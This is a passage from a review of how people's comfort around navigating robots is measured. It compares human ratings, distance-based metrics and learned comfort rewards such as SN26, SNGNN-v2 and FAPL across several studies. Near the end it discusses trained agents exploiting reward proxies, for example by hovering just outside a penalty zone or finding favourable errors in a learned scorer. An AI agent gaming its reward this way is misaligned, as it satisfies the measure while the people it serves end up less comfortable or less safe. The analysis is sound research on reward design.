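The trials also test the formula that Jafari and colleagues used to calibrate the planners, which adds a comfort score and a speed score with equal weight. The distance-based planner had the higher average total in the trials, 1.17 against 0.91, because it was much faster, but the walkers preferred the other planner. This is not surprising, since speed benefits the robot's operator, not the people walking past. A company that relied on the total would have chosen the planner that made people less comfortable.

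The preferred planner also uses more energy. For the 20 kg robot in the earlier examples, whose electronics draw 23 W, driving at 0.72 m/s takes nearly twice as much energy per metre as driving at 1.85 m/s.

Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, tried to improve both planners by adding prediction two seconds ahead. Ten male volunteers, recruited through a mechanical engineering department, each did 20 trials. Prediction made no significant difference to any of the four ratings with either planner, and most of the differences were close to zero. The time-based planner without prediction had a median comfort rating of 4, while the other three versions had a median of 3, but the ratings overlapped heavily. The group was small and unusually favourable towards robots, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

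### Are the scores good enough?

People can prefer one robot to the others and still rate it poorly. The next table shows the main scores on a common scale, where 0% is the lowest possible rating, 50% the midpoint and 100% the highest. The questions differed between experiments, so only large gaps between their scores mean much.

| Agent | How it moved | What people rated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
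| RLSLM | trained policy | comfort and sense of the path | 80% |
| Better of RLSLM's two baselines | planner | the same | 52% |
| Hallway robot, slower operator | remote control | comfort | 76% |
| Hallway robot, time-based forces | planner | comfort | 63% |
| Hallway robot, distance-based forces | planner | comfort | 49% |
| Pepper with social rules | planner | wanting it to move like this | 56% |
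| Pepper without social rules | planner | the same | 47% |

The less considerate agents score close to the neutral midpoint, and the social planners score somewhat above it. Only RLSLM and the robot with the slower operator get scores that most people would call good.

RLSLM is also the only agent in the table that learned from a reward, and people met it only in virtual reality. Its high score may be partly due to the headset, because a virtual agent can't bump into anyone. Participants probably also saw the three agents one after another in the same scene, and if so, a poor rival would have made RLSLM look better. This doesn't matter for comparing which agent people prefer, but it makes the 80% figure hard to interpret on its own.

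An average rating can also hide a dissatisfied minority. With the distance-based planner, walkers gave a comfort rating of 1 or 2 in at least a quarter of the trials. A hospital manager would probably care more about that quarter than about the average. Guillén Ruiz and colleagues asked viewers whether they would mind the robot's path, which is a more useful question because the share who say yes can be compared with a limit set in advance, such as one visitor in twenty.

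The raters were not typical of the public either. All three research groups in the table recruited at universities, and nobody they recruited was older than 41. Before the hallway trials, volunteers rated their trust in mobile robots at 3.84 out of 5, which Jafari and colleagues consider high. Someone with a walking frame, or a parent with a small child, may need more room and more warning. The scores are therefore probably near the upper limit of what an operator should expect in a shopping mall.

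None of these experiments had people rate a trained policy that moved among them and reacted to them. RLSLM's agent followed a fixed path, and Soualhi, Chen, de Heuvel and their colleagues report no ratings. Ratings of planners help because they show what people think of a rule when a robot follows it closely. But several earlier examples show that a trained policy may not follow its reward closely, in which case people would also be rating its mistakes.

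### Room, speed or smoothness

We can learn little about RLSLM's comfort term from its rating, because nobody rated the agent without it. Kou and colleagues compared their other versions only by the shapes of the paths, and on that basis called the agent at σ = 2 overly conservative. They have released their virtual scenes, so other researchers could easily have people rate these versions. If every version had the same smoothing and walking speed, the ratings would show how much of the 4.21 rating comes from the extra room the agent gives people.

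In the Pepper experiment, the social version kept its distance, slowed down, stopped and turned its head, so the ratings don't show how much each behaviour mattered. Nikolovska and colleagues also asked people which style of movement they preferred and why, and the written answers offer some clues. Twenty-nine answers mentioned the robot's head, its gaze or some other sign that it had noticed the person, nine mentioned its choice of path, and three mentioned how close it came.

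Turning the head takes almost no energy and doesn't lengthen the path. If it accounts for most of the improvement in warmth, the robot could skip much of the detour. But it may not suit everyone, since one participant found the glances "a bit creepy".

Some participants also complained about the robot passing behind them. One wrote, "I felt unsafe and a bit scared when it was behind me", and another felt much more comfortable when it crossed in front. These comments conflict with RLSLM, whose social field is stronger in front of a person than behind and so steers the agent behind people. Both findings may be right, because the settings differed. Participants in virtual reality knew the agent's start and goal and could hear its footsteps, while people at a desk had a real machine moving out of sight. The complaints are comments from a few people, not ratings of the two routes, but a designer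 whose robot will work in an office should still test the preference for passing behind before building it into a reward.

The hallway trials are more informative because the four steering methods differ in useful ways. Compared with the distance-based planner, the time-based one left 26 cm more room and drove 61% slower near the walker. Walkers found it more comfortable but less smooth (p = 0.02), so either the extra room or the lower speed must have more than made up for the rougher movement.

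Speed is the less likely explanation, because the operator's robot drove 1 m/s faster than the distance-based planner and walkers still tended to be more comfortable with it (3.54 against 2.97, p = 0.07). It kept 29 cm further away and moved more smoothly. Distance can also affect comfort on its own. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot passed people at nine distances, and their comfort increased with distance.

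But distance doesn't explain why people preferred the slower operator to the time-based planner. Both kept about a metre away from walkers, who rated their distances about equally. The planner even drove at half the operator's speed. Jafari and colleagues suspect that the operator's smoother movement made the difference, but they say they don't know what makes a movement feel smooth to a walker.

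Hesitation may be part of the explanation. The time-based planner reacts early but nearly stops just before it reaches the person. In the smaller trial with ten volunteers, some participants thought this meant the robot was unsure what to do, and they reported more discomfort. One of Pepper's observers likewise wrote that sudden stops made it seem "more machine-like". Vaglio and colleagues' reward function gives a robot credit for standing nearly still in front of a pedestrian, so a policy trained with it could learn this habit. Even a short stop takes more energy than a small detour, so a stop that people dislike is worse for both energy and comfort.

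A robot can also move at the wrong moment. Jafari and colleagues describe one trial in which the distance-based planner waited so long that the walker decided to change sides. The robot moved to the same side at about the same time, then had to swerve back. An operator would probably have picked a side earlier. A distance penalty does not require the robot to show early enough which side it has chosen.

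Some designers therefore write a separate rule for legibility. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares five ways for a robot to move in a hallway and shows that the form of this rule matters. When the robot moved to reveal its destination, people changed their own movement more abruptly and reported a higher workload than when it signalled which side it would pass on and adapted to them. People's ratings of their effort, time pressure and own performance did not differ significantly. People in a hallway probably need to know which side to take, and they can infer little about that from the robot's destination.

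The shape of the path may carry the same kind of signal. According to Jafari and colleagues, a 2025 hallway experiment by Greenberg and colleagues found that people trusted a robot more when its path curved mildly than when it was sharp or smooth. If so, rewarding only the smoothest possible path could make people trust the robot less. A slight but noticeable turn may reassure people by showing them that the robot has begun to make room for them.

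## Whether distance and other stand-ins for comfort track human judgement

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, so most researchers judge a trained agent by measures a simulator can calculate, such as how long it stays close to people. These measures are useful only if they match how people would rate the agent. Two recent projects compared them with human ratings. Closeness at short range explained only a small part of the ratings, and some other common measures explained almost nothing.

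### Testing an agent on its own reward

Soualhi and colleagues tested their comfort field by measuring how long the robot spent within 0.45 m of people, and did not ask anyone to rate it. Yao and colleagues tested their cap on intrusion by measuring how long the robot spent intruding. Both tests measure almost the same thing as the reward.

Such a test is useful because training often fails, but a good result shows only that the agent learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. Suppose a designer mistakenly penalises a robot for standing north of people. If training succeeds, the robot will spend less time north of them, and a test that measures that time will show an improvement. Simulated pedestrians can't expose this mistake, or a mistaken choice of 0.45 m, because they don't feel discomfort.

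To conclude that people are comfortable, the designer also needs evidence from people that the measured quantity correlates with comfort.

### 4,402 rated trips

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (since revised). They collected 4,427 robot trips, 182 real and 4,245 simulated, in indoor areas 6 to 10 m across, and made further versions by removing walls. Raters watched each trip from above, read a randomly chosen description of the robot's task, and rated the trip on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good").

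In all, 49 people scored 6,481 trips. Each survey included 15 control questions, five of them shown twice. The researchers first dropped 15 people who had not answered all of these. For the other 34, they calculated a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Eight people answered the repeated questions too inconsistently, and six strayed too far from the average answers of the most consistent raters. This left 22 raters and 4,402 scored trips. (The numbers add up only if two people failed both tests.)

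Dropping people who contradict themselves is reasonable, but someone who disagrees with the average may want more or less room than most people do. The limit was lenient, a kappa of 0.2, so it kept people who disagreed only mildly. Even so, the remaining scores look more uniform than people's opinions are, and a metric trained on them will tend to be wrong about the people who are hardest to please.

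The table shows how well some common measures correlated with the scores on 211 test trips. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time within 0.4 m of someone | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Share of time within 0.6 m | −0.271 | −0.341 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m | −0.184 | −0.252 |
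| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Smallest distance to anyone | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Directness of the path | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Learned metric | 0.797 | 0.684 |

The first three rows are intrusion ratios, a type of measure many studies report as their social result. More intrusion goes with lower scores, but a straight-line fit explains only 3% to 10% of the variation in scores. With 211 trips, each of these correlations has an uncertainty of about ±0.13.

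The smallest radius matched human judgement best. This does not support the usual boundary of 1.2 m, although the researchers did not test that distance. The robot's minimum distance to any person has a clear rank correlation with human judgement but almost no linear correlation. Perhaps an extra 20 cm matters when the robot is close but not when it is 3 m away. If so, a comfort term should level off as distance increases.

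These figures are a somewhat unfair test of distance as a stand-in for comfort, because the slider measured the overall quality of a trip. The ratings that Kou and colleagues collected similarly mixed comfort with efficiency. A robot that stays far from everyone but never reaches its destination deserves a low score for overall quality. Most trips also seem to have had only one rater, so part of the variation is personal taste and no measure could reach 1.

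### The learned metric

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained a neural network, SN26, to predict the scores. Its input is a step-by-step record of the trip, including the robot's movements, its distances to people and objects, any collisions and the task. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.797 with the scores, which corresponds to about 64% of the variation. The average error was 0.16 for a single person's score and 0.053 on the control trips, where the researchers could average many people's scores.

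Intrusion was a poor predictor by itself, but removing it from the network raised the average error from 0.160 to 0.191, the largest increase for any group of inputs, just ahead of collisions and success. Distance therefore seems to matter mostly in combination with other facts about the trip, which a formula that uses distance alone can't capture.

The researchers split the trips, but not the raters, into training and test sets, so the same 22 people scored both. The result therefore doesn't show how well SN26 would predict the judgement of someone new, let alone one of the people they dropped.

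### Metrics vs Surveys

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer trips, but all were made by a real robot among real people. A wheeled Jackal robot drove through eight situations in a 4 by 5 m laboratory. It passed someone in a corridor, overtook someone, crossed the paths of two or three people, turned a blind corner, or was chased by a curious person. The team ran each situation three times, with controller settings ranging from least to most considerate, for 24 runs in all.

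Trepella and colleagues turned the runs into animations seen from above and showed them to 70 people in Italy, Spain and France. Respondents rated the robot from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early it avoided people. The researchers compared these ratings with eleven calculated measures and kept the correlations that passed two statistical tests.

| Measures that followed at least one rating | Measures that did not |
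|---|---|
| Average distance to the closest person | Social work |
| Time in Hall's intimate zone | Path length |
| Time in Hall's social zone | Total change of heading |
| Time to reach the goal | |
| Average speed | |

The distance measures tracked human judgements of unobtrusiveness, friendliness and early avoidance, while speed tracked only early avoidance. No measure tracked smoothness well. Only time to goal reflected it at all, although the researchers had expected the total change of heading to do so.

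Social work adds up the forces that people and the robot exert on one another in a social force model. It tracked none of the four ratings, even though it accounts for speed and direction and so should be a better measure than distance alone. Martini and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this survey, measured intrusion by the same kind of forces, so this result casts doubt on their earlier finding that their adaptive planner was more intrusive.

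Combining all the measures didn't help either. When the researchers sorted the 24 runs into two groups, once by the survey answers and once by all eleven measures, the groupings matched no better than chance (an adjusted Rand index of −0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). The best combination of five measures reached 0.54, but they found it by trying all 2,047 combinations on those 24 runs, so the match could be luck. The correlations between single measures and ratings also need caution, because eleven measures and four ratings make 44 pairs, and about two would pass a 5% test by chance.

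The settings also varied several things at once. Trepella and colleagues gave some controllers an extra cost for coming near people and tuned some for smoother paths, so a considerate controller may have kept its distance and also done other things that people liked. The published correlations are absolute values, so they don't show whether respondents preferred quicker or slower trips.

In both projects, closeness mattered at short range and path length hardly did. This suits a designer willing to spend energy on detours, because onlookers don't seem to mind a slightly longer route. However, the rooms were too small to test long detours.

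### A robot looks different from close by

Raters in both projects watched the scene from above. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this viewpoint affects their judgement. In virtual reality, 24 people watched a robot drive between two groups of three walkers. They saw each trip from above and from the positions of the walkers nearest to and furthest from the robot's path. The robot passed the nearest walker at 0.95 m and the furthest at 2.53 m.

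Participants rated how disturbing the robot was on a seven-point scale, viewing it from above, from a far position and from a near one. Across three versions of the robot's behaviour, the average ratings were 2.26 from above, 2.23 from far and 2.74 from near. The near rating was significantly higher than the other two. Ratings given from above therefore seem to reflect the experience of a bystander two or three metres away better than that of the person the robot passes closely, whose comfort matters most here.

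Two of the versions differed only in their path. A standard planner followed a smooth curve, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning changed lanes earlier. Both left the same gap, so a penalty based on the closest distance would be the same for both. From the near position, people still rated the early lane change as more sociable (3.50 against 3.15, p = 0.009, uncorrected for multiple tests).

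In the third version, the robot followed the trained policy's path but slowed down and nodded at the participant. This raised sociability from 3.50 to 4.48 in the near position but did not significantly reduce disturbance, which was slightly higher. Pepper's social rules similarly made the robot seem warmer without measurably reducing discomfort. A designer who uses friendliness as a stand-in for comfort may therefore end up with a robot that seems friendly but still comes too close.

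Comfort also depends on when a robot reacts. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a robot drove down the middle of a corridor and moved aside for a person coming the other way. Participants found the robot uncomfortably close if it moved aside at 6 m, while some found the movement confusing at 10 m. The researchers settled on 8 m.

*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that, in a manufacturing setting, the way the robot changed speed affected several ratings, while clearance had no strong effect on most of them. People tended slightly to find the robot more polite when it left more room (p = 0.08). The clearances tested may all have been acceptable, in which case more distance would have done little to improve the ratings.

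### The same distance for different errands

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues argue that a measure must take the task into account. For example, a robot that hands someone a parcel has to enter their personal space. Every intrusion ratio counts the handover as a failure, and a robot trained to avoid intrusion might hold the parcel out of reach. But the researchers' own data contain only trips to a destination, so SN26 has not learned how people judge a handover.

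The data include the urgency of the robot's task. To see what SN26 had learned about urgency, the researchers had it score 101 paths past one or three people, at four speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s and with four tasks. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest speed scored close to zero on every path, and passing close to people lowered the score less. When it carried a deadly virus or fragile objects, high speeds and close passes scored lower. When it was only checking who was in the office, a slow trip or a wide detour lowered the score less.

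Most people would probably judge those errands this way, but the scores come from the network, not from people who rated these paths. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also turned each task description into ten numbers, including how much distance the robot should keep, so the network's inputs contained a judgement about distance as well as facts. Removing the inputs for urgency and preferred speed raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162. The researchers attribute this small effect to inconsistencies in the language model's numbers. It could also mean that raters largely ignored the robot's task.

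Silva, Oliinyk and colleagues (2024) compared two case studies and named the robot's speed, its appearance and the available space as influences on acceptance.

### People differ

In *Perceived Appropriateness*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Zhou (2025) had 30 people walk along a 7.5 m path while an operator drove a large wheeled robot at them in eight ways. For instance, it blocked their way, squeezed them to one side, stopped suddenly or sped up, and once it stood still. Participants then watched two-second clips of their own encounters, 922 clips in all, and rated how appropriate the robot's behaviour was.

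Three people were uneasy even when the robot stood still, and one was content whatever it did. No single distance suits all four, and an average would hide the difference between them.

Zhou then tested how well a program could sort the clips into more and less appropriate ones. Its inputs included the robot's speed, acceleration, distance and angle of approach, and 360 features of how the person moved. It scored 63% with these inputs alone and 79% when Zhou added people's reports of their emotion and attention. The thesis describes these figures as accuracy in one place, but elsewhere gives 0.79 as the area under the curve, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. On either measure, the program did only modestly better than guessing when it used movement alone. The reports of emotion may have helped partly because people gave them in the same questionnaire as the ratings.

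Attitudes towards robots explain some of the differences. Agrawal and colleagues found that anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation between people in how sociable they found the robot, but did not predict how disturbing they found it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that disturbance depends on the robot's behaviour rather than on individual attitudes, but their sample of 24 participants is too small to establish this, since it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3.

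Culture may matter too. Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, imagine a service robot developed in the United States, where strangers avoid touching, and sent to Israel, where a light touch in a crowd is not unusual. People would keep coming closer than the robot was designed for, and it would struggle to find a way through. A robot developed in Israel might seem pushy in the United States. These examples are hypothetical, but they are consistent with Hall's warning that his distances described only the group he had studied.

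### Learning the comfort term from people

If distance misses so much, a designer could let people's judgements define the penalty. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, did this early on with a method called FAPL. They first demonstrated the task 500 times by steering a simulated robot with a keyboard, and let the robot explore on its own. Ten robotics students and professionals then made 1,500 comparisons in total between pairs of 15-second clips, choosing the better clip each time.

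A neural network gave each step of a clip a reward, and training adjusted the network until the clips people preferred had the higher totals. The formula linking totals to choices is the one Hwang and colleagues used to infer weights, but here people's choices shape the whole reward, not just the weights on terms a designer has written. To save effort, the program showed people the pairs of clips for which its predictions were least certain.

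FAPL did much better than policies with a hand-written reward. With 15 simulated pedestrians, it spent 4.8% of the time within 0.3 m of somebody and took 34.1 seconds per trip. SARL, the least intrusive of the hand-written baselines, spent 25.1% and took 38.7 seconds. But the hand-written penalty began at 0.2 m, so it didn't directly discourage those policies from coming within 0.2 to 0.3 m of people, which the test counted as too close. A penalty that began at 0.4 m might have removed much of the difference. The methods also used different training algorithms and only FAPL had demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

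Unlike most such studies, this one also collected ratings from people. Ten participants with an average age of 22 walked around a real robot without knowing which policy was steering it. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of it rated FAPL higher for comfort and naturalness. The other participants gave all the policies middling scores for comfort.

Participants complained that SARL's robot kept stopping suddenly. The reward may not have been the only cause, because Wang and colleagues had made the robot stop whenever a policy called for a turn of more than 90°, to protect the hardware. They also report that robots trained with hand-written rewards can learn to avoid people by repeatedly turning 180°. This safeguard would have made the robot stop suddenly at each of those turns.

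Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, took a simpler approach. They replaced only the comfort term, using an existing network, SNGNN-v2, that had learned from people's opinions of scenes with a robot in them. The network gives each situation s a score from 0 (extreme disturbance) to 1 (none), and the penalty is:

P(s) = δ·(SNGNN(s) − 1)

The designer still has to choose the weight δ. The hand-written alternative was a linear penalty within 0.6 m. The table shows averages over 100 test trips in two busy rooms, each with seven people, a table and a laptop. In the second room, groups could form and break up during the trip.

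| | First room, hand-written → learned | Second room, hand-written → learned |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance per trip, scored by SNGNN-v2 | 17.8 → 4.6 | 22.4 → 5.4 |
| Ran out of time | 50% → 8% | 53% → 4% |
| Hit a person | 0% → 6% | 1% → 1% |
| Hit anything | 2% → 12% | 13% → 1% |
| Steps within 0.45 m of someone | 0.3% → 2.7% | 0.2% → 1.1% |
| Closest distance to a person | 1.46 → 1.92 m | 1.38 → 1.74 m |

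Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned term led to more considerate behaviour. The first row is circular because the network that scored the robot had also trained it. The hand-written agent also took longer to complete its trips, which gave it more time to accumulate penalty. Its total disturbance was four times that of the learned agent, but its disturbance per step was roughly twice as high.

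The results in the other rows are mixed. In these rooms, the learned term made the robot far more likely to reach its destination, and the robot usually stayed further from people. But it came within 0.45 m of someone more often, and in the first room it hit someone in six trips out of 100, while the hand-written agent hit nobody. In a simpler room with one person, the learned agent ran out of time in 26% of trips, compared with 10% for the hand-written agent. The study did not have people rate either agent.

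### Newer comparisons

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, compared three rewards for robots that learn only from recorded trips. One was written by hand, one came from people's comparisons of clips, and one came from a program that compared clips by fixed rules. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 500 tests with six simulated pedestrians, for three training algorithms.

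| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human comparisons | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Comparisons made by rules | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

Rewards based on human comparisons did about as well as the formula with one algorithm, far better with a second and far worse with a third. The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the source of the reward.

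The rule-made comparisons did best every time, but the rules are also hand-written. The program picks the clip without a collision, and otherwise the one with more progress towards the goal. Closeness to people can only weaken that preference, from 0.7 to no lower than 0.6, so it never outweighs progress. A robot that gains a few centimetres by squeezing past someone still wins the comparison as long as it doesn't hit them, although Chen, Fu and colleagues describe the rules as capturing broad social norms. They measured success, collisions and time, but not comfort.

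*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that when a program replaces human raters, the method may then fail on the inconsistencies and biases of real people. In its test with eight participants, however, rewards learned from human ratings did almost as well as those learned from simulated ones. One of the tasks was moving a simulated arm to a target, which is easier to judge than whether a stranger in a corridor feels crowded.

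Other recent systems use human feedback without measuring comfort. *HALO* (2025) describes a reward learned from people's yes-or-no answers to questions about images from a robot's camera. The questions cover whether the robot could turn left or right, slow down or speed up, and whether it is in danger or behaving badly, so they concern the robot's options more than the feelings of anyone nearby. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned human reward, with a weight of 0.2, to the ordinary task reward. The robot succeeded more often and took shorter paths, but the researchers measured clearance, path length and success, not comfort.

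The ten-person trial of FAPL is the only one of these comparisons between learned and hand-written rewards in which people near the robot were asked how comfortable they were. Its result favours learning, but the trial is too small and differs in too many ways to settle the question.

### The case for a formula

Anyone can inspect a hand-written comfort term. Readers can see the misplaced plus sign in RLSLM and calculate that its goal bonus outweighs its social penalty. A similar fault in a neural network would show up only as odd behaviour, if at all. A designer who finds that a hand-written penalty's range ends too close to people can change one number, whereas with a learned term they may have to collect new ratings and train again.

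A formula also needs little data. The comfort terms that start at 0.2 or 0.5 m required no ratings, while FAPL needed 1,500 comparisons and SN26 thousands of scores. A small company tuning a delivery robot for one building is unlikely to collect that many.

A formula also cannot inherit the errors of a model of human raters. SN26 reflects the opinions of 22 selected people, the overhead view and the language model's guesses about each task. A robot trained with SN26 as a reward would learn any errors these introduce. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest this use but have not tried it.

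A formula has errors too. The designer who chooses 1.2 m is effectively a single rater, and has usually never been in the robot's path. Hand-written terms therefore work best where the rule is simple and people largely agree on it, such as not driving between two people who are talking, and worst where acceptability depends on timing, the errand or the person.

### Why training makes a stand-in less reliable

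Suppose a measure has a correlation of ρ with human scores, and both follow bell curves. If a designer picks a trip that is z standard deviations better than average on the measure, its expected human score is only ρz standard deviations better than average. The expected gap between the two is:

gap = (1 − ρ)·z

If a measure's correlation with human judgement is 0.32, about that of the best intrusion ratio, a trip that scores three standard deviations better on the measure should be only about one standard deviation better in people's judgement. With SN26's correlation of 0.80, it should be 2.4 standard deviations better. The harder the designer selects for either measure, the more it overstates the improvement, though the overstatement grows more slowly when the correlation is higher.

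That calculation assumes that the trips resemble the ones people rated. Training usually makes them less alike, because the agent searches for whatever movement earns the most reward, including movements no rater saw. With a formula, it may pass just outside the penalty zone, or spin on the spot if turning carries no penalty. With a learned term, it can find situations where the network's score is wrongly favourable. In SocNavGym's first busy room, the network's estimate of disturbance fell by three quarters while collisions with people rose from none to six. That result is consistent with the agent exploiting such an error, but doesn't prove it.

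A measure also stops distinguishing good agents from bad ones once they all do well on it. This happened in the hallway trials by Jafari and colleagues, where distance couldn't explain why walkers preferred the slower operator to the time-based planner. If a robot already keeps its distance but people still dislike how it moves, more training on the same penalty won't fix that.

Designers can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of the reward and using them only for testing. They can also collect new ratings as the agent changes. FAPL adds the agent's latest movements to the pool of clips it selects from when it questions raters, so they have a chance to mark down new ways of exploiting the reward. With a formula, the designer has to do this by hand, by running the trained robot near people, asking the person it passes most closely whether they were comfortable, and changing the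 penalty if they weren't.
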